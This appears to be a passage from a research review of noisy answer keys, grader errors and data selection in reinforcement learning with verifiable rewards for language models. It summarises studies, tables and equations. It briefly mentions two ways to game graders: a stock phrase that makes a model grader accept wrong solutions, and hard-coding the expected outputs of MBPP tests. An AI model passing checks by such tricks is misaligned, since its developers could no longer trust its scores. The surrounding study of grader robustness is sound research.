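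Removing the parts of the method one after another lowered the score from 57.7% to 54.1%. The filter on the first 100 tokens accounts for 0.9 of these 3.6 points, and the grouping and the choice within groups account for most of the rest. With every part removed, the score was one point below the random baseline in the main comparison. The effect of the 100-token filter is therefore about as large as the difference between these two apparently similar baselines.

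Llama-3.1-8B averaged 57.5% across ten benchmarks when trained on the examples the method selected, against 53.1% when trained on those selected by ratings. The whole lead comes from PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical abstracts. The rating-based student scored 32.0% on it, and the method's student scored 76.2%. Over the other nine benchmarks, the two selections average 55.5% and 55.4%.

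The method showed no clear gain in mathematics. On 56,370 OpenThoughts problems, its selection gave 43.9% and random selection gave 43.1%, with standard errors of two to three points. The dataset had already been filtered for difficulty, which may have left little to remove.

Jin and colleagues also report that their method is 91% more token-efficient than competing methods. This figure counts the trace tokens read during selection but not the training of the fine-tuned model used in step 3. For the medical data, they trained that model on all 23,493 examples, and the score drops if it has had much less training. A developer who wants to avoid training on the full set would need a suitable fine-tuned model from elsewhere.

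### Filters that suit one student and not another

Even an accurate loss is not enough to decide which answers to keep. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) compares several answers to the same mathematics problem, written by stronger teachers, as training data for students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Answers to which the student already assigned high probability gave faster and steadier early gains, especially for the smaller students. Low-probability answers became more useful for the larger students with longer training. A developer who tests a filter on a small model in a short run may therefore choose the wrong data for training a large model for longer. The result also limits the argument of Chandra and colleagues that text close to the student's own writing teaches best, since their main evidence came from students of 2 and 9 billion parameters.

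Filtering on a single measure also discards examples that are bad in only one respect. *Structure Trumps Size* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each dataset on six dimensions. Developers usually discard "distorted" examples, on which models disagree with the given answer, and "mismatched" examples, which have little to do with the target subject. In the paper's controlled experiments, adding a selection of either kind gave better results than clean data on some advanced reasoning benchmarks. A model may disagree with an answer because the answer is wrong or because the problem is too hard for the model, so a filter that removes all such examples also removes hard problems.

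## Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

SFT trains a model on every wrong answer in the training set. In RLVR the model writes the answers itself, so a wrong answer key affects training only when the model produces that answer. Suppose the program samples 16 rollouts for the question about the sum of the primes below 20. Ten reach the correct total of 77, three count 1 as a prime and reach 78, and three reach other totals. The table gives each rollout's GRPO advantage if the key is right and if it is wrong.

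| Rollouts | Answer | Advantage with key 77 | Advantage with key 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77 | +0.77 | −0.48 |
| 3 | 78 | −1.29 | +2.08 |
| 3 | other | −1.29 | −0.48 |

With the wrong key, three of the 16 rollouts score 1 and the rest score 0, which gives a mean of about 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.39. The update therefore favours the mistake over the ten correct solutions. If a typo had changed the key to 770, no rollout would match it, so every advantage would be zero and the group would only waste computing time.

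### Active and inactive wrong keys

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a key like 770 an inactive noisy label and a key like 78 an active one. It defines a wrong key as inactive if the model gives that answer a probability of zero. Language models give almost any short answer some small probability, so in practice the difference is a matter of degree. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16 samples. If it appears once in a group and matches the key, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare mistake that matches the key is reinforced more strongly each time it occurs than a common one.

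The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced between 10% and 90% of the answer keys with wrong ones. For inactive noise, they used strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they chose the wrong keys during training from the incorrect answers the model had just written, because a wrong answer chosen in advance might be missing from a particular group even if the model sometimes gives it. The table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent. The model scored 24.8% before training. The "corrected" columns show results for a method that replaces suspicious keys during training.

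| Wrong keys | Inactive | Inactive, corrected | Active | Active, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

At 90% noise, a model trained with inactive keys learns from the 80 problems that still have correct keys and keeps more than half of its improvement, while one trained with active keys ends up worse than before training. Between 10% and 70%, the two kinds of noise lead to closer mathematics scores than their definitions would suggest, but active noise does more damage on three tests outside mathematics. The average over those tests falls from 56.8% to 46.7% with active keys and from 60.9% to 54.7% with inactive ones. Differences of two or three points could be chance, since the corrected model scores higher with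 50% active noise than with 30%.

Yang and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of whether more data makes up for noise. They kept the noise rate at 50% and increased the training set from 800 problems to 4,000. The mathematics average rose from 36.1% to 40.5% with inactive keys and from 35.5% to 37.8% with active ones. The model still did worse than when trained on 800 problems at 10% noise, even though the larger set has 2,000 correct keys and the smaller one only 720. If both runs lasted the same number of epochs, the larger one also had five times as many updates, so part of its gain may come from longer training.

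### Correcting keys during training

The correction method, Online Label Refinement, relies on a pattern in the early stages of training. The model's accuracy on problems with wrong keys at first rises almost as fast as on problems with correct keys, because what it learns from the correct ones carries over. Yang and colleagues derive a condition for this. Let $\rho$ be the share of wrong keys, $G_c$ and $G_n$ the average size of the advantages on problems with correct and wrong keys, and $\gamma$ the strength of the carry-over. The correct answers to problems with wrong keys become more probable as long as

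$$\rho < \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

If the advantages are equal in size and the carry-over is half as strong as the direct effect, the limit on wrong keys is a third of all keys.

The method trains on the original keys for a few epochs and records the most common answer to each problem in every epoch, along with its share of the rollouts. It then replaces the key with the current most common answer if this share is rising by more than a set amount per epoch and the same answer was the most common one most often in earlier epochs. Suppose the key for the prime sum is 78, and over five epochs 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 of the 16 rollouts answer 77, each time more than any other answer. The share rises by 0.0625 per epoch, which exceeds the threshold of 0.05 that worked best in the team's tests, so 77 becomes the new key.

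At 50% active noise, more than 90% of the answers that met both conditions were correct. Using only one condition lowered the accuracy of the replacements by about 20 points. Averaged over all noise rates, the method improved mathematics scores by 3.6 points with inactive keys and 3.9 with active ones. Ignoring the keys and rewarding the most common answer gave 36.9%, about the same as training with half the keys wrong.

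A standard remedy from image classification, keeping only the examples with the lowest loss, did much worse. It relies on the assumption that wrong labels are hard to fit. With active noise, the model trained this way scored 18.1%, below its starting point. In RLVR, a low loss often means all rollouts in a group got the same score, so this filter keeps the groups from which the model learns nothing.

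The theory behind the correction assumes that the right answer is more probable than the wrong key when training starts. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, the method has no basis for replacing a key that matches it, and could replace a correct key with the model's mistake. The best-known experiment on wrong keys used such wrong answers as its keys.

### Large gains from wrong and random scores

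Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and varied what the grader rewarded. To make wrong keys, they sampled answers from the model before GRPO training, took the most common answer to each question as its key, and kept only the questions where that key differed from the reference answer. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. The table shows its improvement after 300 updates.

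| Rollouts that score 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| those with the model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| those that match a wrong key | 24.1 |
| a random half | 21.4 |
| those with anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

The correctness of the key seems to matter more than these results suggested. The same wrong and random scores did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. On the 2024 AIME, the Qwen model gained 10.2 points from wrong keys and 15.3 from correct ones. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than any of the models, correct keys did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

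Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model writing code in its answers, which it often did even before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and much less often without. Training on wrong keys raised the share of answers with code to about 90%. Across all the rewards that raised this share, 58% of the improvement came from questions on which the model switched from prose to code. Starting every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%.

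The model's use of code explains only part of the improvement. When the team rewarded answers that matched a wrong key only if they contained no Python, the model did as well on MATH-500 as before but improved less on the AMC and AIME. They suggest that many wrong keys are close to the truth, so the rewarded reasoning is mostly sound. They add that a rollout can match a key only if the grading program can find an answer in it, so the model learns to finish and format its answers even when the key is wrong.

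### Starting scores and remembered problems

The starting score of 49.4% may understate what the model could already do. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment and found that the model scored much higher before training if they left out the chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and the model's turns. Training with wrong or random scores brought the model roughly up to that higher score, so most of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that adding one worked example to the prompt, without any training, also raised the same model's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the starting scores in such papers with official or standardised results, and their first example of a baseline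 set too low is the study by Shao and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether Qwen had seen the benchmark before. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to the full problem in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a set published after the model, and none of the 2025 AIME problems, but it completed 20% of those from 2024.

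Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems with random numbers, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them. With correct scores, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random scores, training was unstable, and with reversed scores, which reward wrong answers and penalise right ones, performance collapsed. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from remembered problems. The arithmetic results are also consistent with gains from format and habits, which would be small on problems that need long exact calculations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts every question that changes from wrong to right during training as leaked, which assumes part of its conclusion.

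Memory does not explain how random scores can select anything. They reward right and wrong answers equally often, so the average advantage of every answer is zero. Shao and colleagues suggested that the cap on each update creates a bias, and in a revised version of February 2026 they made this their main explanation. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20% since the rollouts were sampled, a reward no longer raises it but a penalty still lowers it. After a fall of more than 20%, a penalty no longer lowers it but a reward still raises it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. It cannot rise by 20%, since that would take it to 1.02, so the cap can only block penalties after a fall. Training with random scores therefore tends to strengthen what the model already finds likely.

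Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, doubt that this effect is large enough. In their runs with random scores, at most 0.2% of the tokens reached the cap, and they estimate that the cap contributes at least 17 times less to the update than the rest does. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved when they removed the cap and sometimes declined when they kept it. Shao and colleagues had found the opposite, but also reported that whether a run without the cap improved or declined depended on the random seed. Both teams did only a handful of runs, too few to settle the matter.

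Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the strength of the model relative to the training problems. They show that random scores reduce the right answers' total advantage by $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ on average, where $n_c$ is the number of right answers in a group of $G$. In a group of 16, this loss is 4 when eight answers are right and only 0.94 when fifteen are, but it is also 0.94 when only one is right. The loss equals the whole advantage that correct scores would have given the right answers, so it explains why strong models lose less from random scores but not why they improve.

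They did find the effect outside Qwen's mathematics models. A Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on its own reasoning traces rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 updates on random scores, before the training became unstable. They present this as evidence that the gains don't come from the model having memorized the test problems. However, they write that both this model's base and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500, so the result cannot rule out memorization.

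### A verified set of wrong keys

Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the keys in Shao and colleagues' set that earlier work had assumed were wrong, and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the reference listed only one. In other cases, the comparison program had not recognised the same answer written in a different form.

To clean the set, they asked GPT-5 Pro for all valid answers to each problem, compared these with the supposedly wrong key, and had GPT-5 judge the cases that the comparison program might have missed. They read 100 random judgements, revised the instructions to fix the errors they saw, and repeated the check. The last 100 judgements contained no errors, so the true error rate is probably below 3%. The procedure removed 16.4% of the keys and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. Mistakenly removing a wrong key only makes the set smaller, so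 GPT-5 Pro's errors do little harm here.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems for three epochs, with either correct or wrong keys. The model trained on wrong keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on the AIME and 8.5 lower on the AMC. Rewarding any answer in a box did as well as training on wrong keys or better, by 1.2 to 5.6 points. The average drop in score grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. The drop at 10% is uncertain, because the paper gives two figures for the AIME drop at 100%, 10.0 and 11.4 points, and the difference between them is almost as large as the drop at 10%.

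The wrong keys also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. It did slightly better than the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but up to 6.1 points worse with several attempts (pass@k), where the model trained on correct keys beat all the others by 4.6 to 16.6 points. Answers also became shorter as the share of wrong keys grew, and were 5.2% to 23.9% shorter than after training on correct keys. The difference was largest on the AIME, where answers averaged 932 tokens with only wrong keys and 1,343 with correct ones.

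Zhu and Kang attribute these changes to a "confirmation bias loop". The wrong keys are mistakes the model already tends to make, so it matches them easily. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones. Its outputs also became less varied, and training gave it little incentive to explore other solutions.

The cleaning explains only part of the disagreement with Shao and colleagues. In their study, models trained on wrong keys scored 5.0 points lower on MATH-500 than models trained on correct ones, and after cleaning the gap is 9.0 points. But Shao and colleagues also found that models trained on wrong keys gained 24.1 points over the untrained model, whereas Zhu and Kang find little difference on MATH-500. Removing a sixth of the keys could hardly account for that. A more likely reason is that Zhu and Kang measured the starting score better, as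 Wu and colleagues had called for.

Zhu and Kang also tried random keys, whole numbers drawn from 1 to 1,000 regardless of the problem. After two epochs, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. This drop is surprising if wrong keys that the model rarely produces are harmless. One possible but untested explanation is that some random keys are small numbers such as 2 or 12, which the model produces by chance. About one key in fifty lies between 1 and 20, or roughly one in every batch of 64 problems. Groups that match by luck would then supply almost all the updates, rewarding answers unrelated to their questions. Yang and colleagues chose strings that avoid such matches, and at least 10% of the keys in their experiment were correct.

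### Algorithms designed for noisy scores

Changing the training algorithm did not make up for wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang tested five alternatives to standard GRPO when 50% of the keys were wrong. None beat standard GRPO by more than two points on every test, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points behind standard GRPO trained with correct keys. Pass@k did not recover either.

Each of these approaches has a weakness with wrong answer keys. DAPO and truncated importance sampling discard groups in which every rollout gets the same score. This saves the time lost to inactive keys but keeps the groups in which the model matches a wrong key. The modified caps on updates in DAPO and SAPO limit the size of a wrong update but do not correct its direction. Dr. GRPO removes biases in GRPO that exist even with perfect keys. Policy gradient with forward correction adjusts the scores for a known error rate,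 and Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate, but the method assumes that errors occur at random across rollouts. A wrong key gives the same misleading result every time the problem comes up, so the errors do not average out.

Mistakes in real training data might be less harmful than mistakes a model tends to make. Zhu and Kang tested this on text-to-SQL, the task of translating a question in ordinary language into a database query. They drew 600 examples from the training set of BIRD, a widely used dataset, and checked each by hand. One author made corrections, another verified them, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%.

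Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were trained on the original and on the corrected examples. On a test set that had also been checked for errors, the models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. With forward correction, the gap was 5.1 to 16.3 points. The loss is at least as large as in mathematics when the model's own mistakes make up 50% of the answer keys, and it occurs in far bigger models. Part of the loss may reflect conventions rather than errors, since a question about data can often be read in two ways and the corrected training and test sets may favour the same reading.

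### Why some models tolerate wrong keys

In the same spring, Rahman and colleagues reported much greater tolerance of wrong keys, but only in some models. They compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems, such as finding the largest island in a grid. They corrupted a key by replacing it with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong keys, most models did nearly as well as with correct ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong keys. Llama models in both subjects, and a Qwen model on graph problems, began to get worse at 50%.

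The same division appeared with fewer training problems. The table shows results from training on only eight mathematics problems with correct keys. The last column shows how far ahead a model trained on 2,048 problems was on the in-domain tests when the eight-problem run had stopped improving on its training problems.

| Model | Updates until training reward levels off | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AMC | Gain on hard science problems | Lead of 2,048 problems |
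|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 18.7 | 10.5 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 12.7 | 7.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 3.9 | −0.9 |

The small differences in the last column can be misleading for Llama because they were measured after only 55 updates, when the run on 2,048 problems had barely begun. The larger set helps with longer training, and Rahman and colleagues found that Llama needed to train on at least 512 problems to make meaningful gains on new ones. Qwen's mathematics and science scores hardly depended on the number of training problems.

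The second column measures reward saturation. A run is saturated at the first update where its average training score reaches 99% of its highest value. Before that point, training and test scores rise together. Afterwards, the model has little left to learn from its training problems. The models that saturated quickly were generally also the ones harmed most by wrong keys. In mathematics, Llama's training scores rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong keys, so it fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

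Llama's answers remained more varied than Qwen's, but they lacked faithfulness, meaning that the written steps justify the final answer and agree with it. Another language model judged this for a sample of answers. In mathematics, many of Llama's correct answers came after steps that didn't support them, which suggests that it had memorised them. If the prime-sum problem is in the training set, a model can learn to write 77 after any reasoning, and it can learn to write 78 just as easily. A model whose answer depends on its steps can only match a wrong key by changing the steps, which conflicts with what it learns from other problems.

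The evidence that faithfulness is a useful predictor is strongest in mathematics. In science, the judge rated nearly all models' answers as faithful, and on graph problems the Qwen and Llama models had similar ratings. To separate the models, Rahman and colleagues had to combine the two measures by measuring how varied the faithful answers were.

### Training on traces before reinforcement learning

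To test whether preparation matters, Rahman and colleagues prepared several versions of Llama-3.2-3B, which had failed most consistently, before RLVR. They first trained some versions on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned the versions on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. The table shows how test scores changed during RLVR.

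| Preparation | 8 problems, correct keys | 2,048 problems, 70% wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | none or a decline | none or a decline |
| SFT on solutions | none or a decline | none or a decline |
| SFT on traces | modest gain | no meaningful gain |
| Mathematical text, then SFT on solutions | no clear gain | modest gain |
| Mathematical text, then SFT on traces | largest gain | largest gain |

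Training on traces made the model's reasoning more faithful and delayed saturation, which fits the explanation. The model learned to derive its answers, so rewards for correct answers strengthened methods that also work on other problems. But when 70% of the answer keys were wrong, traces alone were not enough, and only the copies that had also been trained on the mathematical text improved. The copy trained on that text and then on solutions also made a modest gain, so the paper's claim that training on traces is necessary is too strong for this setting.

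The tolerance also depended on a large amount of good data. All 43,500 traces had correct final answers, and they outnumbered the problems in the noisy set by more than twenty to one. A developer with that many verified answers could instead use them as answer keys in RLVR.

### What separates the studies

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, attributes most of the conflicting findings on noise in RLVR to the kind of error. Studies that report tolerance to noise often flip scores at random, while Zhu and Kang use wrong keys that follow the model's own mistakes. That distinction cannot explain why Zhu and Kang's findings conflict with those of Rahman and colleagues, because both studies took their wrong keys from the model's mistakes and used Qwen models on mathematics.

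Much of the conflict between these two comes from what they compare. With half of the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang's model scores a little over three points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the score falls by a similar amount, from 77.8% to 74.6%, as active noise rises from 10% to 50%. A model that gains 30 points from correct keys, as Rahman and colleagues' models do, would keep about nine tenths of its gain after such a loss. A team can fairly call the result robust if it looks at the gain that remains, or call it damage if it looks at the points lost.

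The wrong keys also differ in how often the model's answers would match them. Zhu and Kang's set contains only problems on which the model's most frequent answer is wrong, while Rahman and colleagues trained only on problems that the model sometimes solved. If a model solves a problem 14 times out of 16, its most frequent mistake may appear only once or twice, and in many later groups not at all, so a key set to that mistake would have little effect. Some of Rahman and colleagues' wrong keys may also be correct, as in Shao and colleagues' set. If the same share were correct, a nominal 70% of wrong keys would really be about 59%. Retraining one model on Zhu and Kang's set and on Rahman and colleagues' set, after verifying both in the same way, would show how much these differences matter.

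The loss in Zhu and Kang's experiment probably reflects harm from the wrong keys rather than a shortage of correct ones. The experiment could not separate these effects directly, because it replaced correct keys with wrong ones and did not include a smaller clean set for comparison. But in Rahman and colleagues' tests, Qwen models did about as well in mathematics with eight problems as with 2,048, so a set with half of its 12,769 keys correct should contain more than enough. Llama needs more problems, so both effects could contribute to its loss.

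Wrong answer keys do little harm to Qwen2.5-Math's performance on MATH-500. This could be because the model has a strong background in mathematics or because it memorized the benchmark, and nobody has separated the two explanations. Qwen2.5-Math trained on about a trillion more tokens of mathematics than the general Qwen2.5 models, and that text may have included MATH-500 and its solutions. Rahman and colleagues' Llama experiment supports the first explanation, because training on mathematical text made Llama more tolerant of wrong keys, but that text could also have contained benchmark problems. Their Qwen models also improved on science questions after training on mathematics, which memorizing mathematics benchmarks would not explain. Evidence from models other than Qwen is scarce. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model.

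## Errors in the grader and the environment

A grader can misjudge rollouts even when the answer key is right, for example by rejecting 0.5 when the key is 1/2. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, point out that a text comparison rejects $\frac{1}{e^2}-\frac{1}{6}$ when the key is $\frac{6-e^2}{6e^2}$, although algebra shows that the two are equal. A right answer that the grader rejects is a false negative, and a wrong answer that it accepts is a false positive.

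Models that act as graders make both kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) report in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that a stock phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step" can be enough to make a model accept a wrong solution. They measured the error rates of three existing scoring models. On GSM8K word problems, one accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones, and another accepted 22% and rejected 32%. The third, which scored programs, accepted 53% of the faulty ones and rejected 23% of the correct ones.

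Running the code avoids these misjudgements, but only on the inputs the tests cover. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has three tests per problem, so a function that hard-codes the three expected outputs passes without solving the problem.

### When a whole group's scores flip

Suppose that a fault inverts every score in a GRPO group, so that each score $r_i$ becomes $1-r_i$. The group's mean $m$ becomes $1-m$ and its standard deviation $s$ stays the same, so every advantage changes sign:

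$$\hat{A}'_i = \frac{(1-r_i)-(1-m)}{s} = -\frac{r_i-m}{s} = -\hat{A}_i$$

If this happens at random to a share $p$ of the groups, the expected advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}'_i] = (1-p)\,\hat{A}_i + p\,(-\hat{A}_i) = (1-2p)\,\hat{A}_i$$

In the group of eight, two rollouts are right and have an advantage of +1.73 each. At $p=0.2$, a right answer gets +1.73 four times out of five and −1.73 the fifth time, so the average is +1.04, or 60% of the noise-free value. At $p=0.5$ the average is zero, and above that the updates favour wrong answers. By this rule, more training can make up for the noise below $p=0.5$, since the same total update takes 1.67 times as many groups at $p=0.2$ and five times as many at $p=0.4$.

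Plesner and colleagues derive the rule and explain why real training departs from it. Their grader gives −0.25 to any response without a code block, and the noise they add does not change this penalty. When the noise flips the other scores, faulty programs get 1 and correct ones get 0, but a response without a code block still has the lowest score in the group. The model therefore keeps learning to write code blocks even at $p=0.5$.

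The cap on each update also keeps flipped updates from exactly cancelling clean ones, as they otherwise would. Once a token's probability has risen past the cap, a clean reward no longer raises it but a flipped one still lowers it, which pulls the probability back toward its value when the program sampled the rollouts. The optimiser also divides each change by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so an expected advantage 60% as large does not produce parameter changes 60% as large.

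### Random flips in programming and mathematics

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 374 MBPP problems with 16 rollouts per group. A rollout's score was the share of the three tests it passed. The program chose at random whether to invert a group's scores, and made a new random choice each time the problem came up. They evaluated the models on 90 other problems with the true tests, where the untrained model scored 0.487. The table averages two evaluations near the end of training, over three to six runs per noise level. One point is a score difference of 0.01.

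| Groups flipped | Expected advantage left | Score | Difference from clean (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 80% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The loss stays within one point up to 20% noise, reaches about two points at 30%, and grows quickly from 40%. At 20%, the model keeps nearly 99% of the gain from clean training, although the expected advantage is only 60% as large. The intervals include losses of almost three points at 20% and more than four at 30%. They reflect only the variation between training runs, and with 90 test problems, a different set of problems could shift the results further.

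Some of the improvement probably has little to do with programming. The untrained model often ran out of tokens before finishing an answer. In a side experiment, the team made two random draws for each group, one to decide whether its passes became fails and one to decide whether its fails became passes. With both chances at 50%, the training scores were unrelated to correctness on average, yet the model's best score was 0.781, about 70% of the way to the best clean score. The format penalty was the only consistent signal left, so learning to finish and present code may account for much of the gain. The evidence is mixed, because the model reached only 0.599 when a single draw per group decided both changes, reversing every result in half of the groups.

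All three authors work for Handshake AI, which Barber and Denain list among the data vendors that now sell reinforcement learning environments. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the finding that imperfect graders are good enough. The paper's title is bolder than its text, in which Plesner and colleagues decline to set a general tolerance threshold. Their one check outside programming adds little. With one run per condition, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.540 on GPQA Diamond to 0.600 with clean scores and to 0.603 with 30% of groups flipped.

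In an earlier study, *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found a similar tolerance in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, on 57,000 problems with four rollouts each, and flipped all four of a question's scores together. PPO compares a score with a second network's prediction instead of the group's mean. If that network has learned the noisy average, the expected advantage shrinks by the same factor of $1-2p$.

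The model reached at most 75.85% on MATH-500 with clean scores and 72.02% with 40% of the scores flipped, and training collapsed when half were flipped. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise poorly, as it did with wrong answer keys. Lv and colleagues report that Qwen started at only 5%, which is far too low to reflect its ability in mathematics, since the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 53% in tests by Chandra and colleagues. Here too, much of the gain may come from finishing answers in the required format.

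Another of their experiments supports this reading. They ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "first I need to" and "we know that". The score peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the model began to revisit its conclusions until it ran out of space. Rewarding phrases cannot teach mathematics, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed to reach 70%.

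When Lv and colleagues used trained scoring models on open-ended questions, training tolerated less scorer error. The model trained with an 85% accurate scorer won only 4% more of its comparisons than it lost against the model trained with a 75% accurate scorer. Its margin over the model trained with a 65% accurate scorer was 25%. The weakest scorer also gave scores closer together, so its lower accuracy may not be the only cause of the larger margin.

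### Single rollouts and whole groups

Lv and colleagues flipped scores by question because they believed that flipping individual rollouts would only slow training. Plesner and colleagues compared the two methods and found that flipping individual rollouts caused larger losses. The table shows the best score at a noise rate of 10%.

| What flips together | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
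| All scores in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests of one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test of one rollout | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips that affect single rollouts reduce performance by 3.0 to 4.6 points, compared with 0.5 to 1.4 points for flips that affect a whole group. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, but single-rollout flips were more harmful for both models.

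Groups in which every rollout fails may explain why flipping scores separately does more harm than flipping a whole group's scores together. Flipping all the scores in such a group changes nothing, because they stay equal and every advantage stays zero. If each of 16 scores flips separately with a probability of 10%, at least one rollout appears to succeed in 81% of such groups. The update then favours the wrong answers whose scores flipped over the other wrong answers. These updates have no consistent direction, but they add random movement to every step.

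Individual flips also weaken the signal more on hard problems. El Mansouri and colleagues show that, with a false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and a false-negative rate $\rho^-$, noise multiplies the expected GRPO update by

$$(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

where $\sigma$ and $\tilde{\sigma}$ are the standard deviations of the true and the noisy scores. With both rates at 20%, about 54% of the update remains on a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time, and 31% on one that it solves 5% of the time.

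Slower learning would explain Qwen3-8B's results, since its best scores under individual flips came near the end of training. It does not explain GLM-4's results, because when flips affected all tests of a single rollout, GLM-4 peaked after about 60 of 260 steps and then declined.

### Whether longer training closes the gap

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat training as a competition between a model's recurring ways of solving a problem. In their theory, the outcome depends on the share of right answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If this difference is positive, noise slows learning but the model can still learn perfectly. If it is negative, training makes the model worse. The difference equals $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the grader's two error rates, or $1-2p$ when both rates are $p$.

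El Mansouri and colleagues reach a less hopeful result. Their analysis includes the penalty that holds the model near its reference copy. In it, training multiplies the odds of a right answer, compared with the reference copy, by

$$\exp\left(\frac{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}{\beta\,\tilde{\sigma}}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Noise makes the exponent smaller, so the model settles at a lower accuracy however long it trains. A weaker penalty raises that accuracy, and if $\beta$ is close to zero, the loss almost disappears. This may be part of the reason why Plesner and colleagues and Lv and colleagues found small losses, as neither team used the penalty.

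Experiments on small models suggest that extra computing cannot fully make up for inaccurate scores. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, adding false positives and false negatives at random. The resulting gap in accuracy persisted even with many more rollouts per prompt. *VIMPO* (2026), which proposes an alternative to GRPO's comparison within groups, reports that flipping 25% of the scores hurt both its own method and GRPO, though its method stayed ahead, most clearly on the AIME.

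### Correcting the scores

If the error rates are known, a program can adjust each score so that it is right on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the grader as a random channel with separate rates for false positives and false negatives, and derive such a "backward" correction. El Mansouri and colleagues use the same formula, which turns a noisy score $\tilde{r}$ into

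$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r}-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

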